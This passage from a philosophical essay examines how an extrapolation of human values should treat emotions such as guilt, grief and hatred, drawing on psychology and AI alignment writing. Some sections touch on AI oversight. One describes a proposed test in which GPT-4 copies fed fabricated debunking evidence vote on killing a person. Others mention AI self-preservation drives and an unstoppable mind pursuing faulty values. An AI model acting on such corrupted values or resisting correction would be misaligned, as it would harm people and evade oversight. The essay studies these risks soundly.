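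The rats' new liking for salt also came from a bodily state, not from planning. Dayan and Berridge add that when animals have to work for a food, they may need to taste it in the new state before their planning reflects how good it now is. An extrapolation that kept the planning but discarded bodily feelings could lose some of the evidence that planning needs.

People's automatic reactions can also depend on knowledge of causes. *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing* (Melnikoff and Kurdi, 2025) reports three experiments with 2,572 participants. In two of them, participants played a game in which they had to make a scrawny piglet grow by running a machine on either pinecones or seeds. One made the machine dispense what the piglet needed, such as water, and the other made it dispense something that shrank the piglet. After 20 rounds, some participants learned that the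 smallest piglet would win the next contest, while others learned that food and water now had the opposite effects. The researchers then tested participants' reactions before they could use the pinecones or seeds again.

One test measured automatic preferences by how quickly and accurately people sorted words and pictures. The score in favour of the originally helpful fuel was 0.38 when nothing had changed, 0.22 after the goal changed and 0.21 after the effects were reversed. Another test measured how a glimpse of one thing affected people's feelings about the next. There, the score was 0.21 when nothing had changed and 0.03 after either change. People's immediate reactions shifted with what they knew about the game, but not enough to favour the other fuel.

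Earlier experiments seemed to show that automatic reactions don't adjust to such changes, but those experiments used imaginary groups of people instead of pinecones. When Melnikoff and Kurdi repeated that procedure, participants came to think the group that earned them points was morally better, and still thought so after the points changed. This could explain why their automatic preferences stayed the same.

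These results involve objects like pinecones, which people don't love, so they tell us little about deep attachments. Still, they count against the idea that whatever comes to mind automatically is a crude leftover from past rewards. Other studies find that the systems affect one another. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar, 2022) found that people's planning can change the values they have stored. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) found that rats' dopamine response to a food cue fell soon after they had eaten their fill, before they could learn anything new about the cue. *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making* (O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli) finds evidence that the systems use partly distinct groups of neurons, but if they constantly change each other's values, it would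 be hard to keep some and discard others.

### Means that become ends

People also acquire new ends. If a light regularly comes on just before food arrives, a hungry animal may learn to work for the light alone. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. John Stuart Mill described something similar in people who first want money for what it can buy and later want it for itself.

The psychologist Clark Hull believed that all motives come from bodily needs or from learned associations with them. Singh and colleagues review evidence against this view. Hungry rats sometimes explore instead of eating and will cross electrified grids to reach unfamiliar places, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. A conditioned reinforcer loses its power unless food follows it often enough, but the chance to explore stays attractive even when no food follows.

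This difference suggests testing whether an emotion outlasts what first produced it. Suppose a girl called Ada first felt bad about hurting her brother because her parents scolded her for it. If her guilt were only a conditioned response to scolding, it should fade once the scolding stopped. At forty, with her parents long dead, she still feels terrible when she hurts him. Her guilt no longer depends on the scolding, but this doesn't show that she values it for itself. Other people's disapproval may have replaced her parents', or the guilt may be a habit, as when the rat keeps pressing the lever after the cheese has been poisoned.

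Habits make it harder to tell ends from means. People should stop valuing a means, like the penicillin, once they learn that it doesn't work, but a habit can survive that discovery and look like an end to an observer. A real end may also have begun as a means. Ada may have come to care about her brother for his own sake and to want to be someone who would be pained by hurting him. That wish would still be her own even though it began with scolding, just as a pianist who first practised to please a teacher may now love the music.

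### A year with a tracking device

Suppose researchers recruit parents who say they would refuse a drug that took away their fear for their children. They give each family a device that shows where the child is and immediately raises the alarm if anything goes wrong. After a year in which the device never fails, some parents have stopped being afraid when a child is late, and they don't miss the fear. For them, the fear itself was probably a means of keeping their children safe rather than an end, though they may still care about being able to feel it if their child were in real danger.

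Other parents are as frightened as before. Some may not trust the device, which the researchers could check by asking them to bet on whether it will fail. Some may still be afraid out of habit, and the researchers might see that fear fade in a second year. The researchers could also test whether the fear does something useful that the device doesn't, such as making parents listen more patiently when the child gets home.

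Brain scans would add little evidence about which emotions are ends. Dopamine signals in animals respond to cues that merely predict food, so activity in the same circuits when a parent thinks about a child could mark something the parent values for itself or something that predicts another thing the parent values. A scan might still help to distinguish fear from excitement, or show that a parent who claims to be calm is not.

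Researchers may eventually find two mothers whose fear is equally strong and lasting, who both trust the device, and whose fear has no useful effect that anyone can find. One says she would get rid of the fear if she could, and the other says she would not want to be calm while her son might be in danger. Their behaviour and brain data could otherwise be the same. To decide whose fear to keep, the researchers would have to rely on what the women say and whether they would still say it after thinking it over.

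## What goes wrong when the idealized self has lost or changed an emotion?

The two mothers might answer differently after thinking about their fear, but the thinking could also change the fear itself. A mother who spends weeks picturing everything that could happen to her son may grow numb to the danger, or become too frightened to let him leave the house. Either way, her emotions when she gives her final answer differ from those she had when the researchers first asked her. Any extrapolation can go wrong like this, because it relies on the judgement of someone whose emotions it may have altered.

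### Desires that fade

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this treatment or be produced by it, and as irrational if it would fade. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, gives the example of a wish to have children, which would fail the test if it faded under repeated thoughts of dirty nappies, sleepless nights and endless squabbles.

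The test is attractive for emotional traits because it doesn't require a list of good and bad traits. Suppose a bearded teacher humiliated a girl, and as an adult she still dislikes men with beards. If she often pictured bearded men she has since met who were kind, her dislike would probably fade, and few people would think she had lost anything.

Allan Gibbard objected in 1990 that repeatedly picturing the facts, as Brandt's test requires, might weaken decent motives. An honest official knows roughly what a bribe could buy. If he pictured the house, the holidays and the school fees every day for a year, he might start taking bribes, although he would have learned nothing new about whether he should. People who work among the sick sometimes get used to suffering, so someone who kept picturing a famine might also come to care less about it. Under Brandt's test, their compassion would then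 be irrational merely because repetition weakened it.

Hubin thinks it matters why a desire fades. An investor who wants shares only to make money should stop wanting them when she learns that the price is about to collapse. But a man who enjoys tripe may lose his appetite if he keeps picturing where it comes from, and someone who wants to spend their life with a partner might stop wanting to after learning every thought the partner had ever had. These desires fade because of squeamishness or insecurity, and the man's squeamishness gives him no reason to avoid tripe.

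Brandt could limit the number of repetitions so that people took in the facts without going numb. Somebody would then have to decide when numbness begins, which partly means deciding how much compassion a person ought to feel.

### No fixed list of values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that this difficulty is general. If a robot's goal of making paperclips were written in one part of its memory, engineers could give the robot more knowledge and intelligence and then check that the goal had not changed. People's values are mixed up with habits, beliefs and emotions that often conflict, and are not written down separately anywhere. On the view Carlsmith examines, a person's real values are whatever the right procedure would produce from this mixture. The procedure partly creates the values it is supposed to discover, so nobody can check it against them.

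Carlsmith's examples show how much depends on the choice of procedure. Betty is passionate about a cause, but she would reject her passion if she knew it came from a wish to fit in and impress her friend Beatrice. Harriet wants her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she did not want this. Removing the cruel desire from an idealized Harriet puts her wish about herself first, and Carlsmith asks why that wish should win. Coherent extrapolated volition gives priority to such wishes. This works well for Harriet because her wish about herself is the better of the two desires, but we can judge that only by using our own values.

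If the change is large enough, a person may not recognise the result. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This giant self's ideal world contains intricate patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors. It loosely compares their value to happiness and to abstract jazz, but thinks the patterns are probably not conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing on grass, which the giant self considers a terrible mistake. It would give him the same advice whether it understands something wonderful that he cannot, or its feelings have changed so much that he has no more reason to trust it than to trust an alien.

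Full information is the best candidate for an idealization procedure that would suit everybody, but it does not settle a conflict between two things a person wants as ends in themselves. We could let people use whatever procedure they already trust, but they may be torn about which to trust, and some people trust bad procedures. We also can't ask which procedure the idealized person would choose, because we would need a procedure to idealize them first. Suppose a novel regularly turns altruistic readers into egoists, without any false statements or bad arguments. An altruist who hears about this has to decide whether their idealized self should read it. The converts all say the book taught them something, but they would say so even if it had only made them care less about other people.

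Carlsmith allows that many procedures might lead to similar results. Probably none of a person's plausible idealized selves would devote their life to eating bricks. Such agreement gives some guidance even if the selves disagree about much else. But two selves that disagree about compassion could want very different futures.

### The order in which emotions go

The same person can end up as either of two different people. For example, Ana's compassion makes her want to keep her guilt, because guilt stops her from hurting others. Her guilt makes her want to keep her compassion, because she would feel she had wronged people by ceasing to care about them. She also wants a calmer life, which both traits disturb.

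Let each trait add 2 to the score of the other, and let the wish for calm subtract 1 from each. Ana keeps a trait if its score is above zero. The scores depend on which traits she has when she judges:

| Traits Ana has | Score for guilt | Score for compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt and compassion | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Compassion only | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Guilt only | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
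| Neither | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

If Ana judges both traits together, she keeps both. But suppose the procedure first removes her guilt, perhaps because its designers think nobody judges well while feeling guilty. When Ana then considers her compassion, nothing outweighs her wish for calm, so she gives it up too.

The Ana who kept both traits approves of having them, and the Ana who lost both does not want either back. Neither has made a factual mistake. The calm Ana might say she can finally see how much needless pain she used to feel. We therefore can't choose between them by asking whether each approves of herself.

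The second row suggests a way to catch the problem early. When Ana has lost her guilt but kept her compassion, guilt scores 1, so she would want it back. A procedure that asked her about guilt again before moving on would restore it. If the procedure removed both traits at once, asking her later would not restore either.

The result also depends on neither trait supporting itself. Suppose Ana's compassion also added 2 to its own score, because she sees that people in need would be worse off if she stopped caring about them. It would then survive the loss of her guilt with a score of 1, and she would ask for her guilt back. Real compassion probably supports itself somewhat, so it may be more stable than it is in the table.

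Always judging every trait together, from the person's present point of view, would not reliably avoid the problem. Contempt for outsiders and pride in one's own group can support each other just as Ana's guilt and compassion do, so someone who had both would keep both.

### Judging after brain damage

Researchers have studied how adults make judgements after losing part of their emotional life through illness or injury. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio described a patient called Elliot, whose surgeons removed a brain tumour along with damaged tissue in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, and he could list sensible ways to handle a social problem, but he remarked that he wouldn't know what to do even then. He spent hours on trivial choices, lost his job, went bankrupt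 and divorced twice. He also said that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer did.

In 1994, Damasio, Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that patients with similar damage did badly at a card game. Two of the four decks gave large wins but lost money over time. Healthy players learned to avoid these decks, but the patients kept choosing them. Damasio's explanation is that bodily feelings normally warn people away from bad options. But Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found in 2005 that such patients did as well as healthy people when the losses came early in the game. The patients may have had trouble changing their minds about decks that had seemed good at first, rather than lacking feelings to guide them.

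In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage to this region on both sides of the brain, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The patients were more willing than the other groups to sacrifice one person in emotionally difficult dilemmas. In one well-known dilemma of this kind, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if a baby cries, and the only way to keep the baby quiet is to smother it. The patients gave normal answers to easier moral dilemmas and to questions unrelated to morality.

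The patients may judge more clearly without horror at killing, if that horror misleads people, or they may have lost some of their moral understanding, if it helps people appreciate what is wrong with smothering a baby. We would expect the answers that Koenigs and colleagues found in either case, so their experiment cannot show which view is right.

Researchers also disagree about what the patients had lost. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel reported in the same year that patients with this damage were unusually likely to reject unfair shares of a sum of money, though refusing left them with nothing. People often refuse such offers out of anger, so Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza suggested that the damage weakens feelings such as guilt and compassion but leaves anger intact. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel objected that the dilemmas did not properly separate choices that serve the greater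 good from other choices.

In a 2010 study by Liane Young and colleagues, the patients judged failed attempts to harm people, including attempted murder, more leniently than others did. They seem to have given unusually little weight to the attacker's intent, which makes it harder to see them as clear-headed. Nobody would want an idealized judge to discount intent this way, but a designer who removed guilt and compassion to make the judge impartial might cause it by accident.

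### Turning feelings down

People may one day be able to change their emotions deliberately. R. Scott Bakker's short story "Crash Space" (2015) is about people who can adjust their feelings almost at will. Guilt restrains us partly because we can't switch it off. Someone who could, and who wanted a reckless evening, might turn down their guilt and their concern for the future. They would then have less reason to turn either back up, and might decide to lower them further.

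Ana's scores show how this could happen. Suppose she turns down both her guilt and her compassion for one evening, and the support each gives the other falls in proportion. At 80% strength, each trait scores 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, so she still wants both back in the morning. At 40%, each scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so she no longer wants them back and could lose them for good, although she meant to turn them down only for the evening.

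A story and a few invented numbers do not show that this would happen to real people. We already dampen our feelings in small ways, as when we keep still for the dentist's needle, and we don't usually then abolish them. The opposite can also happen with strong emotions, since a furious person may not want to calm down. Ana could protect herself by setting the device to restore her old feelings in the morning, but she would have to do this while she still had the emotions that made her want them back.

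### Leaving something out

The designers of an extrapolation can also forget to include an emotion. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* argues that a future shaped by all human values but one could be nearly worthless. A mind that lacked only boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued pleasant feelings, but not what they were about, might give itself the feeling of having helped a friend without helping anyone. A mind that didn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them.

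The argument depends on how values combine. If novelty, conscious experience and contact with reality contributed equally and simply added up, losing one would remove a third of the total value. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that they combine more like numbers multiplied together, so that losing any one of them reduces the total to zero. A mind that cared nothing for novelty would also give up all of it for the slightest gain in something it did care about.

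Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. It also calls making such a list a fool's errand, because nobody knows how our values would change if we eliminated a single emotion.

Katja Grace, who studies risks from AI, objected that his examples of getting values slightly wrong involve the complete loss of something important, while many errors would be smaller. An extrapolation that made people a little less easily bored would hardly lead them to repeat the same afternoon forever. People's values also differ already, and most of us don't think a future shaped by our neighbours' values would be worthless. The danger also depends partly on whether the mistake can be corrected. A mind that nobody could stop might follow a faulty description of human values to a terrible extreme, but a society that could still change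 course might notice the problem and fix it.

Patient S.M. and Jo Cameron lack fear but still care about other people, which is evidence against the idea that losing any emotion ruins everything. Their cases don't refute Yudkowsky, who claims only that some single losses would be ruinous. The evidence is also limited because both women live among people who have the emotions they lack, and neither has had the chance to design a future. Still, their cases suggest that other traits can partly make up for a missing emotion. For example, someone who never felt bored but loved her friends would want to hear their news, so she would not want every day to be the same.

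### Keeping too much

A procedure can also fail by leaving a harmful trait in place. Hawkins's *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* discusses Quoyle, the main character of Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News*. Quoyle grows up in an unloving family and loathes himself. He marries Petal Bear and adores her, even though she insults him, steals from him and disappears for weeks with other men. When she dies in a car crash while leaving him for a lover, he can't stop mourning her, even though he knows she was leaving him.

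More information about Petal Bear would probably not help Quoyle. He changes only after a kind aunt persuades him to move to Newfoundland, where he finds friends and work he is good at. Hawkins also describes Celie in Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, whose husband beats her and tells her she is stupid. She comes to believe him, so she expects little from life. She eventually leaves him, largely because she gets to know two women who refuse to put up with such treatment.

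Hawkins concludes that the problem is more than a lack of information. Theories that give final authority to a person's own point of view need an account of which conditions would improve that person's judgement, and she doubts they can provide one without abandoning or modifying that authority. If Quoyle wanted to go on adoring his wife, a rule that removed only the emotions people disown would not help him either.

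Whole societies can have the same kind of problem. Adam Smith described conscience as an imagined impartial spectator, which people form by judging others and noticing how others judge them. Ben-Moshe points out in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that such a spectator may share its society's prejudices. A spectator formed among slaveholders might be well informed and fair to every slaveholder while ignoring the people they enslaved.

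Ben-Moshe's remedy is a universal spectator, who considers the interests of everyone an action affects. This spectator gives the right answer about slavery, but a slaveholder might reply that his own spectator already considers everyone who matters. Smith thought that people want to deserve approval as well as receive it. A slaveholder who wants to deserve it has some reason to ask how he looks to a person who doesn't share his society's assumptions, and much more reason than one who wants only his neighbours' good opinion.

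Making the observer more perfect is not a safe alternative. Roderick Firth thought any plausible description of an ideal observer would be partly a description of God. Ben-Moshe objects that such an observer loses touch with human feeling, so it is unclear how we could know its reactions or why they should matter to us.

### Advice from a better self

Peter Railton proposed in 1986 treating the idealized self as an adviser. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, calls this the advice model. On this view, what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want the actual you to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids instead.

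Michael Smith used a similar idea to explain what people have reason to do. A squash player has just lost and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But if the real player got that close, he would lose control, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court.

On the advice model, an idealized self who felt no grief could still advise Marta to keep her capacity for it. But the adviser's emotions may influence the advice. A self who has lost both grief and any understanding of why people value it would probably advise her to get rid of it.

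Norlin (1995), in *Review of Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains how the philosopher Connie Rosati developed this worry. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her idealized self, acting as her adviser, can't fully understand how much this hurts them without empathizing with them. But if the woman has no empathy herself, she may not care what her adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her loves it.

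Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. Someone can taste both liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming a different person, but choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of resolute insensitivity means choosing what kind of person to become. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change her personality so completely that she might have none of her own left on which to base a preference.

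Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown that such an adviser is impossible. Rosati's objections may also not apply to an adviser who knows only what the actual person is capable of knowing. That would bring the adviser closer to the person, but a woman incapable of empathy would then have an adviser who didn't understand her friends' hurt either. Beaulieu (1997) defends the full-information view by counting people's ideals among the things that motivate them. A tactless woman would then have a reason to listen to a kinder adviser if she admired kindness, but not if she saw nothing good in it.

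Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach unworkable. In one of his examples, an adviser who had kissed many times could not experience another kiss as a first kiss. Similarly, an adviser who had lived through every possible bereavement might be unable to appreciate what it is like to lose someone for the first time.

### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch raised a more basic challenge in 2005. We replace a watch's battery because there is a correct time, which the watch may fail to show. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a new battery could not make it more accurate. Enoch argues that people who think our desires make things good have no independent truth for better desires to track, so they need another reason to idealize. He suspects that they usually idealize because the results look more plausible, which he doesn't think is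 enough. But he exempts philosophers who openly set out to revise our ordinary ideas about value.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, compares idealization to an ice cream tasting. To find out which flavour somebody likes best, we might rinse their mouth between samples, change the order and make sure they are equally hungry each time. These precautions help them experience each flavour accurately, and we can take them without knowing which flavour ought to win. In other choices, idealization should likewise give people an accurate idea of what each option would be like. Someone who wants a thing only because they have a false picture of it doesn't really want the thing as it is.

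Sobel's reply is a good reason to give an idealized self more knowledge, but it justifies changing that self's emotions only if they distort its understanding. If Fred understands Steve perfectly and hates him anyway, the reply gives no reason to remove the hatred.

Sobel's reply may even be a reason to leave emotions in place. He quotes Henry Sidgwick, who thought that people's desires show what is good for them only if they can foresee how an outcome would feel as well as what would happen. Someone who cannot grieve has trouble foreseeing how a life with grief would feel. If we removed Marta's grief in an extrapolation and then asked whether she wanted it back, she would be like someone choosing between two flavours when she could taste only one. She might remember grieving for her husband, but Elliot also remembered being moved by things that no longer moved him. It would be better to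 ask her before removing the grief, even though she would then answer as someone who still grieves.

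## What should an extrapolation do with an emotion whose status is unsettled?

Marta might want to keep her capacity for grief if we ask her before removing it, but not want it back if we ask her afterwards. When neither answer is clearly better, we can't tell whether she values grief for its own sake or only because it supports other things she values. But her idealized self must either have that capacity or lack it, so we have to choose without knowing. Wrongly removing it may be much worse than wrongly keeping it, or the reverse.

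### The cost of each mistake

Suppose there is a 20% chance that grief is a terminal value for Marta. (All the probabilities and losses for emotions in this section are inventions, which only show how the reasoning works.) If it is, discarding it destroys something she values for its own sake, which we can count as a loss of 100. If grief is only scaffolding and something else can do its work, keeping it gives her needless pain, which we can count as a loss of 10. The expected losses are:

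- discarding grief: 0.2 × 100 = 20
- keeping grief: 0.8 × 10 = 8

We should therefore keep grief, even though it is probably only scaffolding. If *p* is the probability that grief is a terminal value, discarding it is better only when 100*p* is less than 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be below 1/11, or about 9%.

A debunking argument could lower *p*, but Mogensen and MacAskill (2022) argue in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty* that such an argument should not lower *p* to zero. Zero would mean that no future evidence could change our minds, and the debunking argument may be unsound. If it halved *p* to 10%, keeping grief would still be slightly better, with an expected loss of 9, against 10 for dropping it.

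They also consider an argument against the belief that pain is bad. Suppose someone can electrocute one person to stop two others from suffering the same thing. If harm is all that matters and pain does no harm, both options are equally good, so the possibility that pain is harmless can't affect the choice, however likely it is. Similar reasoning applies to grief, since we would discard it because it hurts. If evolutionary considerations also halved our confidence that needless pain is bad, the expected loss from keeping grief would fall from 9 to 4.5. The expected loss from discarding it would stay at 10, so the case for keeping grief would be stronger than if we had doubted only that grief is a terminal value.

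So far we have treated discarding as permanent. Suppose instead that we would have a 90% chance of noticing the mistake and restoring Marta's grief, which would limit the total loss to 10. The average loss from wrongly discarding it would then be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. The expected loss from discarding would be 0.2 × 19 = 3.8, which is less than the 8 from keeping. With only a 50% chance of restoring it, the expected loss from discarding would be 11, so keeping would be better. The two options are equal when the chance of restoring it is two in three.

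For a living person, a chance that high may be unrealistic, since someone who has lost an emotion may not ask for it back. An imagined self is easier to restore, because an AI can extrapolate Marta once with grief and once without it, then compare the results. The loss becomes hard to reverse only when the AI acts on one of the results.

Hatred gives a different result because it harms other people. Imagine a man who hates a neighbouring people, with the same 20% chance that his hatred is a terminal value and the same possible losses to him. His hatred also does 50 worth of harm to its targets, whether or not he values it for itself. Keeping it has an expected loss of 58, against 20 for discarding it. Keeping it would be better only if the chance that it is a terminal value were above about 55%, compared with 9% when there is no harm to others. If the harm were above 100, discarding the hatred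 would be better even if it were certainly a terminal value. But most of this harm comes from what the man does. If he could hate his neighbours without being able to hurt them, keeping his hatred would again have the lower expected loss.

People will also disagree about the losses. Pearce might count the needless pain of grief as 50, which would make discarding grief better. Someone who counts the loss of grief as 100 only because grief is familiar should apply the reversal test to that figure.

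### Vetoes and commands

Coherent extrapolated volition originally included a rule with a similar effect. Yudkowsky suggested that people's extrapolated wishes should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, especially when the wishes are far from anything people now understand. He imagined an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. That chance is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, though it may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

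He also wanted the AI to leave options open where humanity's future depends on decisions people have not yet made. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

Suppose most extrapolated people thought guilt was pointless, for reasons that present people could not follow. This would not be enough to justify removing guilt from everyone. But if they thought we would regret losing it, that could be enough to stop a plan to remove it.

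Rewording a command as a veto shouldn't reduce the agreement it needs, because Yudkowsky measures a veto by how much of the future it rules out. A veto on futures where nobody can feel guilt leaves nearly everything else open. Pearce's followers could reword their command as "Stop letting people feel guilty!", but that would rule out every future where anybody feels guilt. Only a narrow range would be left, so this veto should need about as much agreement as a command.

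The rule doesn't always protect existing emotions, either. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to reveal which of today's normal practices would horrify us later, as slavery does now. If our future selves were horrified by the effects of hatred, they could veto those effects without agreeing on how to redesign anyone's feelings.

But we can't use the rule to decide which emotions the idealized selves should have. If the procedure has already removed their guilt, they may see no reason to veto its removal from everyone else. In the same paper, Yudkowsky also worried that a built-in demand for compromise would be almost impossible to remove later, because people would have to compromise about removing it. He therefore demoted the rule to an option humanity might choose to adopt, and would build it in from the start only if it did not make the first design too hard to change.

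### Changing emotions slowly

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in his January 2009 essay *Changing Emotions*, where he argued that some changes are easy to name but very hard to carry out. His main example is a man who wants to spend a week as a woman. Yudkowsky thinks this would require rearranging much of the man's brain, and that the man might then be unable to make sense of his own memories. One reader, a trans woman, objected that the example assumes gendered behaviour is built into the brain at birth.

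The essay's warning about emotions doesn't depend on that assumption. Yudkowsky writes, "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." He asks why an earlier self's plan to return should bind the later self. A summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Changing Emotions*, a later discussion page, recommends creating new emotions only with superintelligent help, and "slowly and conservatively even then".

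Going slowly could help Ana, whose guilt and compassion support each other. She wants both traits restored as long as they are above half strength. If she turns them down ten percentage points at a time, she will want them back at 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, which gives her four warnings before she stops caring, whereas going straight to 40% would give her none. But going slowly helps only if she acts on the warnings. Someone who compared each stage only with the one just before it might find every step too small to worry about.

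Yudkowsky does not want to keep our present emotions forever. He doubts anyone will still want chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun grows cold. But he expects random changes to make things worse on average, so there must be criteria that distinguish good changes from bad ones. He ends the essay by asking what those criteria are, so the advice to go slowly doesn't settle whether guilt should stay.

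Leaving emotions alone while everything around them changes isn't neutral either. A man with a violent temper can do far more harm if he controls a missile than if he lives in a village without one. Extrapolation itself causes a similar problem. Ruth feels guilty about Tom and a few other people she has wronged, but an idealized Ruth who "knew more" would know about everyone her choices had ever harmed. If she stayed as sensitive to guilt as she is now, she might feel crushed all the time and judge badly as a result. The procedure could make her less sensitive so that she felt about as much guilt as before, or it could keep her sensitivity and let the guilt grow, but either choice changes something about her guilt.

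A temporary trial might teach Ruth more than a permanent freeze. She could live with less guilt for a month, return automatically to her old disposition with her memories intact, and then decide. She would still judge that month with her old emotions, but she would know what it had been like.

### A parliament of moral views

Dale and Saad worry that an AI might abandon good values because of a bad debunking argument. They think it is safer for an AI to respond too little to such arguments than too much, because a wrong response could make a safe AI dangerous, and even the right one would not fix an AI that was already dangerous.

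Dale and Saad propose giving power to a group of AIs with very different outlooks rather than to a single AI. The group would act only when its members largely agreed, and human overseers could replace members to correct its mistakes. As a small test, they suggest tuning three copies of GPT-4 to think like a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would give the three fabricated evidence that the belief that premature death is bad evolved for reasons unrelated to any moral truth. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If the killing required a unanimous vote, one member's refusal would save the person.

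One member might accept that guilt's evolutionary origin discredits it, while another might think its origin is irrelevant. They would not agree to remove guilt, so it would stay. But the same rule would let a single member block the removal of hatred while it was hurting people. Dale and Saad acknowledge that their approach suits only situations where waiting is fairly safe, unlike combat or motorway driving.

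Unlike Dale and Saad's version, an older version of the idea gives more seats to the more plausible views. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how confident you are in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. Bostrom (2009) introduced this version as a rough metaphor for acting under moral uncertainty, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) works it out in more detail.

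In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The theory she finds most likely counts only human welfare, so it favours the pork pie. But her delegates would probably settle on the curry, because none of them strongly objects to it.

For guilt, suppose that 20 of 100 delegates think it is valuable for its own sake and 80 think it is only a means. One option is a compromise in which people keep the capacity for guilt but it fades once they have made amends. Each group scores the options on its own scale:

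| | Keep guilt as it is | Compromise | Remove guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 delegates who value guilt for itself | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| 80 delegates who think it is only a means | 0 | 85 | 100 |

In a simple majority vote, the 80 would remove guilt and ignore the others. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. If everyone voted for their favourite, there would be an 80% chance of removing guilt and a 20% chance of keeping it unchanged. The smaller group would expect 20 on its own scale, and the larger group would expect 80. The compromise gives them 90 and 85, so all the delegates should vote for it. In fact there is no lottery and the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates do not know this in advance.

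This method never compares one group's scores with the other's, so nobody can win by claiming huge stakes. With expected losses, they could. If losing guilt counted as a loss of a million under some theory, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the theory is right would outweigh every other figure in this section. In the parliament, that theory's delegates would get a thousandth of the seats. They could still bargain, perhaps by conceding on phobias and embarrassment in return for support on guilt.

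The method can also fail to give a stable answer. Imagine three equally large groups:

- The first prefers keeping guilt to reducing it, and reducing it to removing it.
- The second prefers reducing guilt to removing it, and removing it to keeping it.
- The third prefers removing guilt to keeping it, and thinks a reduced guilt would be worst of all, because it would hurt people without improving them.

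In pairwise votes, keeping beats reducing, reducing beats removing, and removing beats keeping, each by two to one, so the result could depend on which vote came first. Newberry and Ord admit this is a major theoretical defect. Considering many decisions together reduces the problem but makes the bargaining much harder to work out.

Somebody also has to set the weights. Newberry and Ord use your own degrees of confidence, but an extrapolation could use those of Ruth as she is now, her idealized self or the designers. An idealized Ruth without guilt might give guilt's defenders hardly any seats. Using the designers' confidence would bring back the reliance on a single person's verdict that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. Ruth's present confidence seems the fairest place to start, though she may never have thought about the question. Dale and Saad don't need weights, but somebody must still choose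 the members and decide how much agreement to require.

### Defining values by evolution

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, objects that nobody knows whether coherent extrapolated volition would produce a single answer. He proposes that an AI learning human values should define them as humans' evolved preferences about outcomes. These include a liking for flowers and for temperatures around 75°F, and a sense of fairness that helps people live together.

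In a debunking argument, an evolutionary origin is a reason for doubt, whereas Dearnaley uses it to identify what counts as a human value. He describes the proposal as a scientific target for research and doesn't claim that evolved values are objectively right. He admits that evolutionary psychology is far from mature and that many of its current hypotheses may be only plausible stories.

Dearnaley's definition makes it hard to criticise evolved emotions. If hatred of outsiders produced evolved preferences about what should happen to them, those preferences would seem to count as human values. He can criticise a trait as maladaptive when it no longer suits our surroundings, as when a taste for sugar leads to diabetes. But that criticism would not apply to a cruel trait that suits its surroundings, such as hatred that helped a group to take its neighbours' land and raise more children.

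Several readers raised related objections. One argued that human values conflict and include ambition and a desire for dominance, which would be dangerous in an AI. Dearnaley answered that his definition covers only what the great majority of people share and leaves the rest open, so it ranks some outcomes and not others. He also agreed that some human drives, such as self-preservation, would be dangerous for an AI to have on its own behalf.

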